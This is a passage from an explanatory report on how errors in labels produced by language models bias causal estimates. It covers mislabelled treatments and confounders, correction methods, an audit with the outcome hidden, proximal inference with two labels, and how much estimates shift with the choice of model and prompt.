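As the treatment becomes rarer, the model's accuracy rises but the treatment-effect estimate gets worse. If 1% of 10,000 people received the treatment, a false-positive rate of 3% means that 297 people are wrongly flagged as treated, compared with only 70 who are correctly flagged.

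Adjusting for confounders does not solve the problem, because the factor applies separately within each group of people with the same covariates. It is smallest where the treatment is rarest. With inverse propensity weighting, the researcher also has to estimate the propensity scores from the faulty labels. Someone the model wrongly labels as treated in a group where treatment is rare then gets a very large weight.

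### Why more data do not help

As with a labelled outcome, more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value, because the factor stays at 0.69. With 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of coaching would run from about −2 to 16 points, which is imprecise but contains the true value of 10. With 10,000 people it would run from 4.0 to 9.8, ending just below the true value, and with a million it would run from 6.6 to 7.2.

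Battaglia, Christensen, Hansen and Sacher made this point about variables generated by machine learning, and their work underlies the software package *ValidMLInference*. Its documentation includes a simulation of 16,000 records, 5% of them treated, with a true effect of 1. False positives and false negatives each make up only about 0.8% of all records. The uncorrected estimate still averaged 0.83, as the formula predicts, and its 95% interval excluded the true value in all 1,000 runs.

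Labeling errors matter more with language models than they did with human coders. A team that coded 500 notes by hand had wide confidence intervals, which could include the true effect despite some coding errors. A model can label a million notes, which narrows the intervals but doesn't remove the bias from its errors.

### Correcting the estimate from error rates

If a researcher knows v and u, the obvious remedy is to divide the estimate by v − u. Battaglia and colleagues worked out a correction for regressions that needs very little information. It uses F, the number of false positives as a share of all records, whereas the false-positive rate used so far is a share of the untreated records only. The researcher can estimate F from a small separate sample that does not record the outcome.

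The simplest case has no covariates and as many misses as false positives. If the model flags a share q of the records, the factor becomes

$$v - u = 1 - \frac{F}{q(1-q)}$$

Their main application concerns pay in 16,315 job postings for accommodation and food services in San Diego. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on human labels, had classified 2.4% of them as remote. To measure F, Battaglia and colleagues drew 1,000 postings at random and read the 26 that the model had classified as remote. Nine were not remote, so F is 0.009, and F divided by q(1 − q) is about 0.38.

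The uncorrected difference in log pay between remote and other jobs was 0.65. Multiplying it by 1 + 0.38 gives 0.90, as Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026) report for this correction in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*. Dividing it by 1 − 0.38 gives 1.05, which Farahat quotes from Battaglia and colleagues. Multiplication is an approximation that works well when the errors are few compared with the flagged records, but here a third of the flagged records were wrong. The two versions of the correction, which both rest on nine postings, imply that remote jobs pay about 2.5 times as much as other jobs with multiplication and about 2.9 times as much with division.

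Christensen and colleagues account for that uncertainty with a bootstrap, which creates many artificial datasets from the real one to see how the estimate varies. Ordinary resampling would copy the wrong labels and reproduce the biased estimate. Their version instead draws an artificial true label and an artificial model label for each record, and the two disagree as often as the real ones do. It generates the outcome from the true label and runs the regression on the model's label. The bias in the artificial data shows how large the bias is in the real data. In San Diego this gave an estimate of 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.06. In simulations with 8,000 records and few errors, about 94% of the method's 95% intervals contained the true value. That share fell to 79% when only 5% of records were treated and about a third of the records flagged as treated were wrong.

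The correction requires that the model's errors be unrelated to anything else that influences the outcome and not vary systematically with the covariates. The treatment effect must also be the same for everyone, or vary only with covariates included in the regression. The sample used to measure the errors can be much smaller than the main dataset, but not tiny.

The classifier may also have missed remote jobs, but the number is unknown because nobody read the 974 unflagged postings in the San Diego sample. Christensen and colleagues assumed as many misses as false positives, because they saw no reason to expect the classifier to err more in one direction. Doubling the assumed number of misses barely changed their preferred estimate, but this check assumes that the missed remote jobs pay about the same as the ones the classifier found.

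*Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates* (Christensen and Hansen, 2026) is a guide to these methods for economists, who seldom have large validation samples. The Python package needs only the false-positive share and the size of the sample used to estimate it. *MLBC*, the version for the statistical language R, also demonstrates a method that uses no checked labels. In the example, the true effect is 2 and 20% of the labels are wrong. The ordinary estimate is 1.25, and the corrected one is 1.98. The method assumes the shape of the outcome's distribution among treated and untreated people, then finds the mixture of the two distributions that best fits the data. The example's data have exactly the assumed shape, but real salaries or test scores may not, and the mismatch would be hard to detect without checked labels.

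### When the missed cases are unusual

So far, the coached people the model missed were as likely to stop smoking as those it found. Suppose instead that doctors write more indirectly about patients who are doing well ("still going strong since the Tuesday group"), and the model often doesn't recognise these remarks as coaching. It still misses 300 coached people, but 37% of them stopped smoking, compared with 27% of the 700 it found. The flagged group's success rate drops to 25.1%, the unflagged group's rises to 20.6%, and the estimated effect falls from 6.9 to 4.5 points, even though the model's accuracy, precision and sensitivity have not changed.

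Farahat derives the general formula. With s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate,

$$\hat\tau = (v-u)\,\tau + [v(1-s)+us]\,\Delta_1 + [(1-v)(1-f)+(1-u)f]\,\Delta_0$$

Δ₁ is the average outcome of the treated people the model labelled correctly minus that of the treated people it missed. Δ₀ is the average outcome of the false positives minus that of the untreated people the model labelled correctly. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, both are zero and only the first term remains. In the example, Δ₁ is −10 points and its multiplier is 0.24, which accounts for the loss of 2.4 points.

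The multiplier is large because it depends mainly on the share of treated people the model misses, which is 30% here. The 300 missed people are only 3% of the unflagged group and hardly change its average, but their absence changes the flagged group a lot. This is a form of differential error, and dividing by v − u does not correct it.

### Remote jobs on LinkedIn

Farahat's own data suggest that such errors can be serious. The data cover 35,618 American job postings on LinkedIn from 2023 and 2024, all with a salary. Employers had marked 4,787 of them (13.4%) as remote in a separate field. Farahat ignored that field at first and had Qwen-2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, classify each job as fully remote or not from the posting's title and description, without the salary field. Farahat then estimated the difference in log pay between remote and other jobs, comparing postings within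 ten groups based on industry, experience level and type of work.

The estimate was 0.086 with the model's labels, meaning that remote jobs paid about 9% more. It was 0.150, or about 16%, with the employers' field. When Farahat corrected the model's labels by reading a sample of postings, the estimate was about 0.14.

A precision check would not have revealed the problem. Of the 2,450 postings the model flagged as remote, 300 had not been marked remote by employers, but 86% of those described remote jobs in their text. Judged by the text, about 95% of the model's flags were right. But the model missed 2,637 postings that employers had marked as remote, or 55% of them. Within the same group of jobs, the postings it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it found.

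Posting length explains much of this pattern. The model tended to find remote jobs when a short posting mentioned remote work at the top and to miss them when a long posting mentioned it once. It missed 45% of the remote jobs in the shortest fifth of postings and 63% in the longest fifth, where pay was highest. So a model's errors can be related to salary even if it never sees the salary.

To separate the two kinds of error, Farahat replaced some of the model's labels with the employers' and repeated the regression:

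| Treatment variable | Regression estimate | Average gap for remote jobs | Average gap for other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' field | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.214 |
| Model's labels | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.124 |
| Model's labels without false positives | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.125 |
| Model's labels without misses | 0.153 | 0.142 | 0.210 |
| As many misses, but chosen at random | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.180 |

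Removing the false positives made the estimate slightly worse, presumably because most of them were in fact remote jobs. Removing the misses eliminated the bias. The last row shows that about a third of the bias came from the number of misses and two thirds from which jobs the model missed. A correction that counted only the 300 false positives and assumed an equal number of misses would have raised the estimate from 0.086 to about 0.10.

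The employers' field may differ from what a careful reader would record from the posting. Of the postings that the model missed when judged against that field, only about 27% said in their text that the job was remote, and 51% said nothing either way, so uninformative texts, rather than poor reading by the model, could explain many of the misses. But the model also missed about half of the remote postings when judged against the text itself. Even when Farahat counted silent postings as not remote, the reading of the sample implied that 12.7% of all postings were remote, while the model flagged 6.9%.

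### Whose effect does a regression estimate?

The last two columns of the table report different effects. The average effect on the treated is the effect on those who received the treatment, here the pay gap for remote jobs. The average effect on the untreated is the effect the treatment would have on everyone else. In a study of coaching, the effect on the treated shows whether coaching helped the people who got it, while the effect on the untreated is the one needed to decide whether to extend it to others. The average treatment effect is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group.

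An ordinary regression with covariates usually gives none of these averages when effects differ between people. Suppose 1,000 jobs are in software, of which 400 are remote and pay 5% more, and 1,000 are in retail, of which 20 are remote and pay 30% more. The average effect is 17.5% over all 2,000 jobs, 6.2% for the remote ones and 20.5% for the others. A regression that adjusts for sector weights each sector by its number of jobs times the remote share times the non-remote share, which is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 240 for software and 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19.6 for retail. The estimate is 6.9%, close to the 6.2% average for remote jobs.

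The smaller group's effect gets the larger weight, a general result that Farahat takes from the economist Tymon Słoczyński. In the LinkedIn data, the employers' field marks 13% of jobs as remote, and the effect for those jobs gets 81% of the weight. The model missed half of the remote jobs, which made the group look smaller and raised its weight to 92%. This shift in weight caused about a fifth of the bias, and distortion of the two effects caused the rest.

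The weighting matters even with perfect labels. With the employers' field, the average gap over all postings is about 0.20, while the regression gives 0.15. The outcome imputation and propensity weighting described at the start of this report estimate the average over all postings, so a team using either method could publish a different number from a team using the regression, even with identical labels. Farahat also cautions that these pay gaps are causal effects only if the groups of jobs are comparable apart from remote work. The groups probably aren't entirely comparable. In the group where remote work was rarest, the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.24 when Farahat compared only postings from the same industry, experience level and type of work.

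### Which kind of error does more harm?

If the errors are unrelated to the outcome and the treatment is rare, false positives cause most of the bias. In the coaching example, the estimate would be 97% of the true effect with the same 300 misses and no false positives, but 79% with the same 270 false positives and no misses. Farahat calculates that when 3% of units are treated and the model finds half of them, misses cause as much bias as false positives only if they are about 33 times as numerous.

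The balance changes quickly when the missed units have unusual outcomes. If their average outcome exceeds that of the units the model found by a quarter of the treatment effect, three misses per false positive are enough to tip it. If the gap is half the effect, 1.4 are enough. The ten groups of LinkedIn postings had between 4 and 15 misses per false positive, and pay in missed and found postings typically differed by about half the effect. False positives do little harm when they resemble treated units, as when a job with one office day a week is labeled fully remote.

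For San Diego, the share of the bias caused by false positives depends on the postings that nobody read. If the misses among them were random and as numerous as the false positives, that share would be 97%. If the missed jobs paid more by half the treatment effect, it would be 58%, and with twice as many misses it would be below half.

Misses were the main error in a test of one small model with one prompt on a single dataset. On the same LinkedIn postings, the DistilBERT classifier made about 2,700 false positives and 2,500 misses, measured against the employers' field. One reason for the false positives is that its human trainers counted a job as remote if it allowed one day a week at home. A larger model might also overlook fewer remarks in long texts. The formulas hold for any label, but a researcher has to read some unflagged records to find out which case applies.

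### An audit that hides the outcome

Researchers usually check a label by reading some of the records the model flagged, because there are few of them and the errors are easy to find. Misses are harder to find because they are scattered among the far more numerous unflagged records. A random sample of 250 LinkedIn postings would contain only about 18 misses.

Farahat's audit therefore samples from both sides:

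1. The researcher writes down what counts as treated, including awkward cases such as hybrid work.
2. A simple regression predicts from the covariates how likely the model is to flag each record. The researcher sorts the records into ten groups by this score and divides each group into flagged and unflagged records.
3. Two readers independently judge between 150 and 300 records from all twenty sets and quote the phrase that decided each case. One reader is a person and the other may be a language model. Neither sees the outcome or the label under test.
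4. The readers settle disagreements by the written rule. If a text says nothing, they record that, and the researcher computes the estimate under both possible answers.
5. The first results show which sets contain the most harmful and least certain errors, and the readers take most of the second batch from those.

For each group, the researcher then starts from the averages based on the model's labels and adds the average discrepancy that the readers found, counting each record in proportion to how many it represents. Since the readers' records include the outcome, this captures errors that are related to it. (A later section covers the theory of such corrections.)

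Farahat read 650 postings this way, with Claude as the second reader. The first 350 contained 62 misses and 8 false positives, from which Farahat estimated that misses caused 91% of the bias, with an interval from 58% to 99%. The readers also checked 336 of the 28,500 unflagged postings that had no remote keyword and found no remote jobs. This check mattered because, before the second batch, each posting read from this set represented about 300 others, so a single overlooked remote job could have moved the estimate.

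Hiding the outcome mattered for the human reader. Farahat first read 200 postings with the salary visible and later reread them with it hidden. The association between remote work, as Farahat judged it, and higher pay was about three times as strong when the salary was visible. The sample is small and the difference only just statistically significant, but it shows how a reader who half expects remote jobs to pay well can create the effect through their labels. Claude's judgements showed no such change. Hiding the outcome also requires care. Farahat at first deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, which in 6% to 12% of postings also removed the words that said the job was remote.

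The two readers agreed on only 67% to 73% of postings before they applied the rule, mostly because they differed on what counts as remote. The corrected estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.19. That interval contains the uncorrected 0.086, so the audit alone does not prove that the model's labels gave the wrong answer. The employers' field, which covers all 35,618 postings, is stronger evidence. Farahat estimates that an audit with this label would need 2,100 to 3,000 postings to reduce the standard error of the effect on the treated to 0.03, however many postings the model had read.

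Sometimes it is easier to improve the label. Farahat noticed that when a posting's location was just "United States", the employer had almost always marked the job as remote. Labeling these postings as remote raised the share of remote jobs found from 45% to 72%, and the uncorrected estimate from 0.086 to 0.124.

### Mislabelled treatment in before-and-after comparisons

Many studies of policies use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in an untreated group from the change in a treated group. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Suppose coached smokers cut down by 6 cigarettes a day and the others by 2, so the coaching accounts for 4. With the labels from the start of this section, the flagged group cuts down by 4.9 and the unflagged group by 2.1, so the estimate is 2.8 instead of 4, which is again the true effect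 multiplied by about 0.69.

This design protects against bias when the model tends to miss coached people who always smoked less than the rest but cut down by the same amount, because the difference in levels cancels out. The bias remains if the model tends to miss those who cut down most.

Farahat cites two studies, by Denteh and Kédagni and by Negi and Negi, showing that mislabelling the treatment changes which effect the design estimates. Negi and Negi correct for this by modelling how the mislabelling arises. Their correction needs a variable that affects the labelling but not the outcome, and it assumes that the unobserved influences on the labelling and the outcome are jointly normal. An audit avoids those assumptions if the texts state who was treated.

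## What happens when the model labels the confounders?

When the model mislabels a confounder, adjusting for that label leaves part of the confounding in the estimate. Errors in labelling the outcome or the treatment distort the comparison between treatment groups directly.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new heart drug makes patients more likely to return within three months. Its records reliably show who took the drug and who came back, but only the nurses' notes show who was frail on admission. Half of the 10,000 patients were frail. Doctors gave the drug to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others. Whether or not they took the drug, 50% of the frail patients and 10% of the others came back, so the true effect is zero.

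Without adjustment, 42% of those who took the drug came back, compared with 18% of the rest, a difference of 24 points. A language model now labels frailty from the notes and is right for 90% of the frail patients and 90% of the others:

| Model's label | Took the drug | Patients | Really frail | Came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | Yes | 3,700 | 97% | 48.9% |
| Frail | No | 1,300 | 69% | 37.7% |
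| Not frail | Yes | 1,300 | 31% | 22.3% |
| Not frail | No | 3,700 | 3% | 11.1% |

In both label groups, patients on the drug were 11.2 percentage points more likely to come back than patients not on it. Adjusting for a label that is 90% accurate removed only about half of the confounding. Of the patients labelled frail, 10% are not frail. Doctors seldom gave the drug to patients who were not frail, so these mislabelled patients make up 3% of those in the group who took it and 31% of those who did not. Inverse propensity weighting gives the same 11.2 points, because the propensity scores estimated from the labels are 0.74 and 0.26 instead of 0.8 and 0.2.

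At 80% accuracy the estimate would be 17.6 points, at 95% it would be 6.4, and at 99% it would still be 1.5. When a model mislabels the outcome or the treatment at rates unrelated to anything else, the errors shrink a real effect but cannot create one. Here, the same kind of error in the confounder labels produces an estimated effect where there is none. Using the model's probabilities as the covariate doesn't help if they are 0.9 for some patients and 0.1 for the rest, since they sort the patients into the same two groups as the labels.

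### When the text holds only part of the confounder

*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* gives a general formula for what remains. Let L be the label, or the text itself, and let μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) be the expected outcomes with and without the treatment for people whose true confounder is X. Among people with L = l, the bias is

$$\big(E[\mu_1(X)\mid T{=}1,l]-E[\mu_1(X)\mid l]\big)-\big(E[\mu_0(X)\mid T{=}0,l]-E[\mu_0(X)\mid l]\big)$$

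Among the patients labelled frail, the expected return rate is 46% overall, 48.9% for those on the drug and 37.7% for those not on it. The bias is therefore 2.9 + 8.3 = 11.2 points, as in the table.

The formula does not include how well the model reads. If the nurses failed to record frailty in some notes, some confounding would remain even if the model read every note perfectly. In the same paper, the researchers tested this on the records of 19,435 stroke patients and 38,597 intensive-care patients, using simulated outcomes. A language model turned each patient's recorded data into a short description, and the researchers estimated individual treatment effects from the descriptions alone. The best of these methods had an average error of 0.192 for the stroke patients and 0.274 for the intensive-care patients. The researchers' own method had lower errors, 0.116 and 0.179, but it adjusts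 for recorded confounders, and the hospital has no such records of frailty.

### An older warning about accuracy

Whether a better classifier helps depends on what it predicts. In *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021) produced artificial texts and controlled how strongly a hidden confounder influenced the wording. The texts came from a 16-word vocabulary, a topic model, and a small version of GPT-2. The true effect was +0.1, but ignoring the confounder gave an estimate of −0.1.

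One method trained a classifier to label the confounder and corrected the estimate for the classifier's measured error rates. With this method, more accurate classifiers tended to give smaller errors in the causal estimate (the correlation was about −0.57 on all three kinds of text). Whenever accuracy exceeded 80%, the corrected estimate was within 0.05 of the truth.

Two other methods, matching and inverse propensity weighting, used propensity scores from a classifier trained to predict the treatment from the text. On the simplest texts, more accurate classifiers gave somewhat better estimates (correlations between accuracy and error of −0.23 and −0.43), but on the GPT-2 texts accuracy had little relation to error (0.11 and 0.01). A valid propensity score depends only on the confounders, whereas a classifier can become more accurate by using anything in the text that is correlated with the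 treatment, even if it has no bearing on the outcome. The classifiers in this study used only which words occurred, so the size of their errors is of historical interest, but the same objection applies to a modern model that predicts the treatment.

### Notes written after the treatment

Now suppose the hospital assigns the drug at random, so there is no confounding, and 30% of the patients in each group are readmitted. The team still adjusts for frailty, using follow-up notes written three months later. The drug makes people drowsy, and nurses tend to describe patients as frail if they are drowsy or have just been readmitted. Suppose they describe as frail 20% of the patients who neither took the drug nor were readmitted, 50% of those who only took the drug, 60% of those who were only readmitted, and 90% of those who took the drug and were readmitted. The model copies the nurses' descriptions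 without error.

Among patients described as frail, 43.5% of those on the drug came back to hospital, against 56.3% of those not on it. Among patients not described as frail, the figures are 7.9% and 17.6%. The adjusted estimate is −11 points, so the drug appears to keep 11 in every 100 patients out of hospital, even though it has no effect and was assigned at random. Adjusting for frailty as described causes this error. Patients without the drug were mostly described as frail because they came back, whereas many patients on the drug were described as frail because they were drowsy.

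Wood-Doughty and colleagues therefore rule out matching on text that the treatment has influenced, and warn that such text can also bias weighting. Correcting for the classifier's errors also becomes harder, because the team needs a separate error rate for every combination of treatment, outcome and other covariates.

The usual safeguard is to keep only notes time-stamped before the treatment. That is necessary, but the team also has to ask how the notes affected care. Wood-Doughty and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a doctor's notes may change a patient's care as well as record it. If doctors prescribed the drug because a note described the patient as frail, the team should adjust for that description, even where it was wrong. Training leakage can also bring later information into the labels, even if the notes are early.

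### Two imperfect labels instead of one

Most corrections need true values for some of the reports. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) covers the case where none are available, perhaps because privacy rules forbid reading the notes. In its example, researchers compare clot-dissolving drugs with blood thinners after a stroke, but the tables do not record whether the patient had an irregular heartbeat. The method labels this missing confounder twice, using two separate texts written before the treatment.

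Suppose the hospital also has notes from physiotherapists. One model labels frailty from the nurses' notes and another from the physiotherapists' notes. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The team can then add a column to the first table:

| Label from the nurses' notes | Took the drug | Labelled frail from the physiotherapists' notes | Came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | Yes | 87.8% | 48.9% |
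| Frail | No | 65.4% | 37.7% |
| Not frail | Yes | 34.6% | 22.3% |
| Not frail | No | 12.2% | 11.1% |

In every row, the return rate is 5 points plus half the percentage in the third column. The same rule holds for patients with and without the drug, so the drug has no effect. The team found the right answer without knowing who was frail or how often either model was wrong.

The rule is an example of a bridge function, a formula that turns one imperfect label into the outcome we should expect on average. Call the nurses' label Z and the physiotherapists' label W. For each treatment t, the team looks for a function h that satisfies

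$$E[Y\mid t,z]=\sum_w h(t,w)\,P(w\mid t,z)$$

for both values of z. In the example, h is 0.55 for a patient with W = "frail" and 0.05 for any other, with or without the drug. Averaging h over all 10,000 patients gives the return rate if everyone took the drug (30%) and if nobody did (30%). Chen and colleagues do this with two regressions. The first predicts W from the treatment, Z and the recorded covariates. The second predicts the outcome from the treatment, the predicted W and the same covariates, and its coefficient for the treatment is the estimated effect.

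The method needs several conditions. Among patients with the same true frailty and the same recorded covariates, W and Z must be unrelated, W must be unrelated to the treatment, and Z must be unrelated to the outcome once we know the treatment. Both labels must also carry some information about frailty. Chen and colleagues arrive at their design by way of four mistakes:

1. Adjusting for one label as if it were the confounder. This gives the 11.2 points of the first table.
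2. Using text written after the treatment. The labels then depend on the drug or the outcome directly, which breaks the conditions.
3. Taking both labels from the same text. A misleading sentence can then cause the same mistake twice. If W and Z always agreed, the calculation would return 11.2 points again.
4. Using the same model for both texts. In theory this is allowed if the texts are independent given the confounder, but in practice it gave worse estimates.

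### The odds-ratio check and the results

Nobody can test these conditions directly without the confounder's true values. Chen and colleagues propose a rough check based on the odds ratio of the two labels. This is the odds that W is "frail" when Z is "frail", divided by the odds that W is "frail" when Z is "not frail". A ratio of 1 means that the labels are unrelated, so at least one of them probably contains no information about the confounder. A very high ratio suggests that something besides the confounder also links them. Chen and colleagues go ahead with the estimate only if the ratio's whole 95% interval lies between 1 and an upper limit, which they set at 2.

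On simulated data with a true effect of 1.3, the check separated the good designs from the bad ones:

| Source of the labels | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, two texts | 1.35 to 1.42 | 1.304 | 1.209 to 1.394 |
| Two models, two texts | 1.82 to 1.94 | 1.343 | 1.273 to 1.425 |
| One model, same text twice | About 10¹⁶ | 1.430 | 1.405 to 1.495 |
| Two models, same text | 7.9 to 8.4 | 1.407 | 1.376 to 1.479 |

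The "texts" here were only sets of four numbers, and one of the two "models" had learned from the true confounder.

A harder test combined real notes and diagnoses from intensive-care patients with simulated treatments and outcomes, and the diagnosis served as the hidden confounder. Two open language models, FLAN-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B, labeled whether each patient was likely to have the diagnosis. Adjusting directly for one model's labels gave large bias in every setting. The two-model design passed the check for narrowed heart arteries (with heart-ultrasound and radiology notes) and for heart failure (with heart-ultrasound and nursing notes), and both estimates had little bias. When the check failed, the estimates were often biased. For high blood pressure, the labels were only 49% and 52% accurate, worse than always giving the more common answer.

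The limit of 2 suits weak labels. In the hospital example, the conditions hold exactly, but the odds ratio is about 21 because two accurate labels of the same confounder tend to agree. If half the patients have the confounder, the odds ratio between two independent labels stays below 2 only if each label is less than about 71% accurate. A team with a strong model would have to raise the limit, but how far depends on the labels' accuracy, which the team can't measure. Chen and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the analyst's knowledge of the subject.

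### Can two models make independent mistakes?

Because the diagnoses were on record, Chen and colleagues could check whether the labels were still related among patients with the same diagnosis and covariates. An odds ratio of 1 would mean independent mistakes:

| Diagnosis | Notes | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed heart arteries | Heart ultrasound, radiology | 1.63 | 1.09 |
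| Heart failure | Heart ultrasound, nursing | 2.07 | 1.16 |
| Narrowed heart arteries | Radiology, nursing | 2.35 | 1.33 |

Using a second model brought the mistakes much closer to independence. Chen and colleagues suspect that a single model relied on what it had learned in training and gave similar answers whatever the note contained. But none of the ratios reached 1, partly because of the patients themselves. When the researchers read some of the notes behind the last row, they found a patient whose lung cancer had influenced both descriptions. Lung cancer was not among the covariates, and changing models would not remove the link it created.

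In the hospital example, if the mistakes are independent, both labels are wrong for 1% of the patients. If both were wrong for 3%, with each label still 90% accurate, the estimate would be 3.9 points instead of zero, and at 5% it would be 6.7. Dependence as weak as in the last row of the table would add only 0.6 points. Weak dependence did more harm in the clinical notes, probably because those labels contained so little information about the diagnosis that even a small shared error had a large effect. In the heart-failure case, which passed the check, the odds ratio was between 1.15 and 1.38 before accounting for the diagnosis and 1.16 afterwards, so a large part of the agreement between the labels came from something other than heart failure.

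Language models, including the most advanced ones, often disagree, and Yang and Wang argue from this that each has its own pattern of errors. This is somewhat encouraging for the two-model design, but models that often disagree can still share their worst mistakes. A later section discusses these correlated errors.

### When the wording is the treatment

When the treatment is a feature of a text that people read, the rest of the text can be a confounder. Fong and Grimmer asked 1,886 people to rate biographies of congressional candidates from 0 to 100. A researcher might ask whether a military background raises the rating. But biographies that mention military service may also differ in length and in what they say about education and family, and any of these differences could affect the rating.

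Adjusting for the whole text is impossible because the text determines whether the candidate has a military background, so positivity fails. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) prove in *The Confounder Trap* that adjusting for a language model's summary can fail in the same way. If the best possible classifier predicts the treatment from the summary with error rate R, at most a share R/α of the documents have propensity scores between α and 1 − α. With an error rate of 2%, at most 20% of the documents have scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and the estimate depends on those documents.

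Their remedy is to remove the words that define the treatment before the model learns its summary. "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" become "I … this book" and "I … this movie", which still show the kind of product but not the sentiment. Removing everything that predicts the treatment would also remove the confounders, which predict it by definition. The method suits treatments that depend on a known list of words but is harder to apply to politeness or confidence.

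In *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2025) have a language model write the texts, or repeat existing ones word for word. The model produces the text from a long list of numbers, which researchers can read directly if the model is open. For Llama 3, Imai and Nakamura used the 4,096 numbers computed for the last token. A neural network condenses these into a summary that helps to predict the ratings, with separate predictions for biographies with and without a military background. After training the network, they estimate the propensity score from the summary alone. If the network also had to predict the treatment, as in some earlier methods, the summary would reveal the treatment and positivity would fail again. The final estimate averages the differences between the two predictions, as in outcome imputation, and uses inverse propensity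 weights to correct for prediction errors.

Confounding can remain even when a model writes the text, because a model asked to add military experience may change other things that usually go with it. The method therefore relies on separability, meaning that one could change the feature of interest without changing anything else that affects the rating. In simulations with 4,000 generated biographies, the estimates were accurate when separability held, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When Imai and Nakamura made the treatment and the confounder two overlapping topics, both about politics and college, every method failed, including theirs. In that case, propensity scores close to 0 or 1 were a warning sign.

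With the real ratings, the estimated effect of a military background was 4.9 points (interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two earlier methods gave −4.3 and an implausible 45.7, and all their propensity scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99. Nobody knows the true effect, though Fong and Grimmer had also found a positive association. The labels are also crude, because a biography counted as military if it contained "military", "veteran" or "army". A campaigner for veterans' benefits might count and a former navy pilot might not, and the errors described in the previous section apply.

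Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, steer a model's internal features to produce texts that vary in the treatment. Simple comparisons of these texts still gave biased estimates, because the texts mixed the treatment with other content, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

### Asking the model for confounders that nobody recorded

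If no text mentions the confounder, a researcher can still ask a model to guess it. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) automates this with a method called ProCI. The model is given the variables in a study and names a plausible missing confounder. For a job-training programme, it suggested access to childcare, a criminal record and employment history. It then chooses a type of distribution for the new variable, uses each person's covariates, treatment and outcome to set that person's distribution, and draws a value from it. When the researchers instead asked the model for values directly, it gave many people nearly the same one.

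These values contain no new information about anyone. In one of the paper's examples, the model infers a high income from prompt surgery and a good recovery despite a severe scan. This inferred income depends on the treatment and the outcome, as does the frailty in the follow-up notes.

The guesses give the right effect if they follow the true distribution of the confounder among people with the same covariates, treatment and outcome. In the hospital example, a model given no notes could guess that frailty affects 95% of the patients who took the drug and came back, 69% of those who took it and did not, 56% of those who came back without it, and 12% of the rest. Adjusting for values drawn with these probabilities gives an effect of zero. If the model instead labels each patient frail with a probability of 50%, the estimate is 24 points. Both sets of guesses fit the records equally well, so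 the estimate depends on what the model assumes about frailty. The covariates that NATURAL guesses carry a similar risk, though the post offers some evidence about its writer.

ProCI adds confounders until they pass a statistical test. The same model predicts what would have happened to each person under the other treatment, and the test checks whether the treatment is unrelated to these outcomes once the covariates are known. The justification is that a language model's knowledge may cover all the relevant confounders, but that is in doubt. Passing the test also means only that no relationship was detected, which is more likely in small samples.

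In the paper's results on two public datasets, one on job training and one on twins, the added confounders reduced the error in the average effect in 13 of 20 comparisons on held-out data and increased it in the other 7. In the worst case, the error rose from 0.147 to 0.322. The paper nevertheless reports consistent improvements. Both datasets are standard benchmarks that may have been in the models' training data.

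Asking a model only to name possible confounders is safer than asking for their values, because no invented value enters the estimate. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini each to suggest three unmeasured confounders for four published studies. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, all four suggested genetic susceptibility and workplace exposure to substances such as dust, neither of which the study had measured. ChatGPT's suggestions tended to be vaguer than the others'. A researcher can look for data on a suggested variable, or calculate how strong its effect would have to be to explain the result away.

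## How often do conclusions change with the choice of model and prompt?

Most of the worked examples so far have used one model with one prompt. A researcher can choose among dozens of models and word the prompt in many ways, and each combination produces slightly different labels for the same texts. The choice matters little if the estimated effect stays about the same across combinations, but otherwise it accounts for part of the finding.

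### Why another prompt gives another estimate

The label is normally the model's most probable answer. Suppose the model gives "stopped" a probability of 0.52 for a smoker's vague report. Rewording the prompt may lower that to 0.48, which changes the label to "still smoking", while a report at 0.98 keeps its label under any sensible wording. Rewording therefore mainly affects borderline reports. If coached smokers write more of those than other smokers, the estimated effect of coaching changes too.

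*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* lists several sources of instability besides prompt wording, including vaguely defined concepts, the model's leanings, the rule for turning a written answer into a label, and the way researchers combine several answers. In its tests on business texts, small design choices shifted the results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

A formula from Ludwig and colleagues shows what a researcher can learn from such shifts. When model A labels the outcome in an ordinary regression, the estimate is

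$$\hat\beta_A = \beta + \lambda_A$$

Model A gives an estimate of β + λ_A, where β is the coefficient that the true values would give and λ_A is the coefficient from a regression of model A's errors on the treatment. Model B gives β + λ_B on the same texts. The difference between the two estimates is λ_A − λ_B, because β cancels out. So if two models disagree about the effect, at least one of them is biased, and the researcher can see this without a validation sample. Models that agree may still share the same bias.

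### Eighteen models and 2,361 hypotheses

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. Their term "LLM hacking" comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result (p < 0.05). With a language model, the researcher can also change the data, by switching models or prompts.

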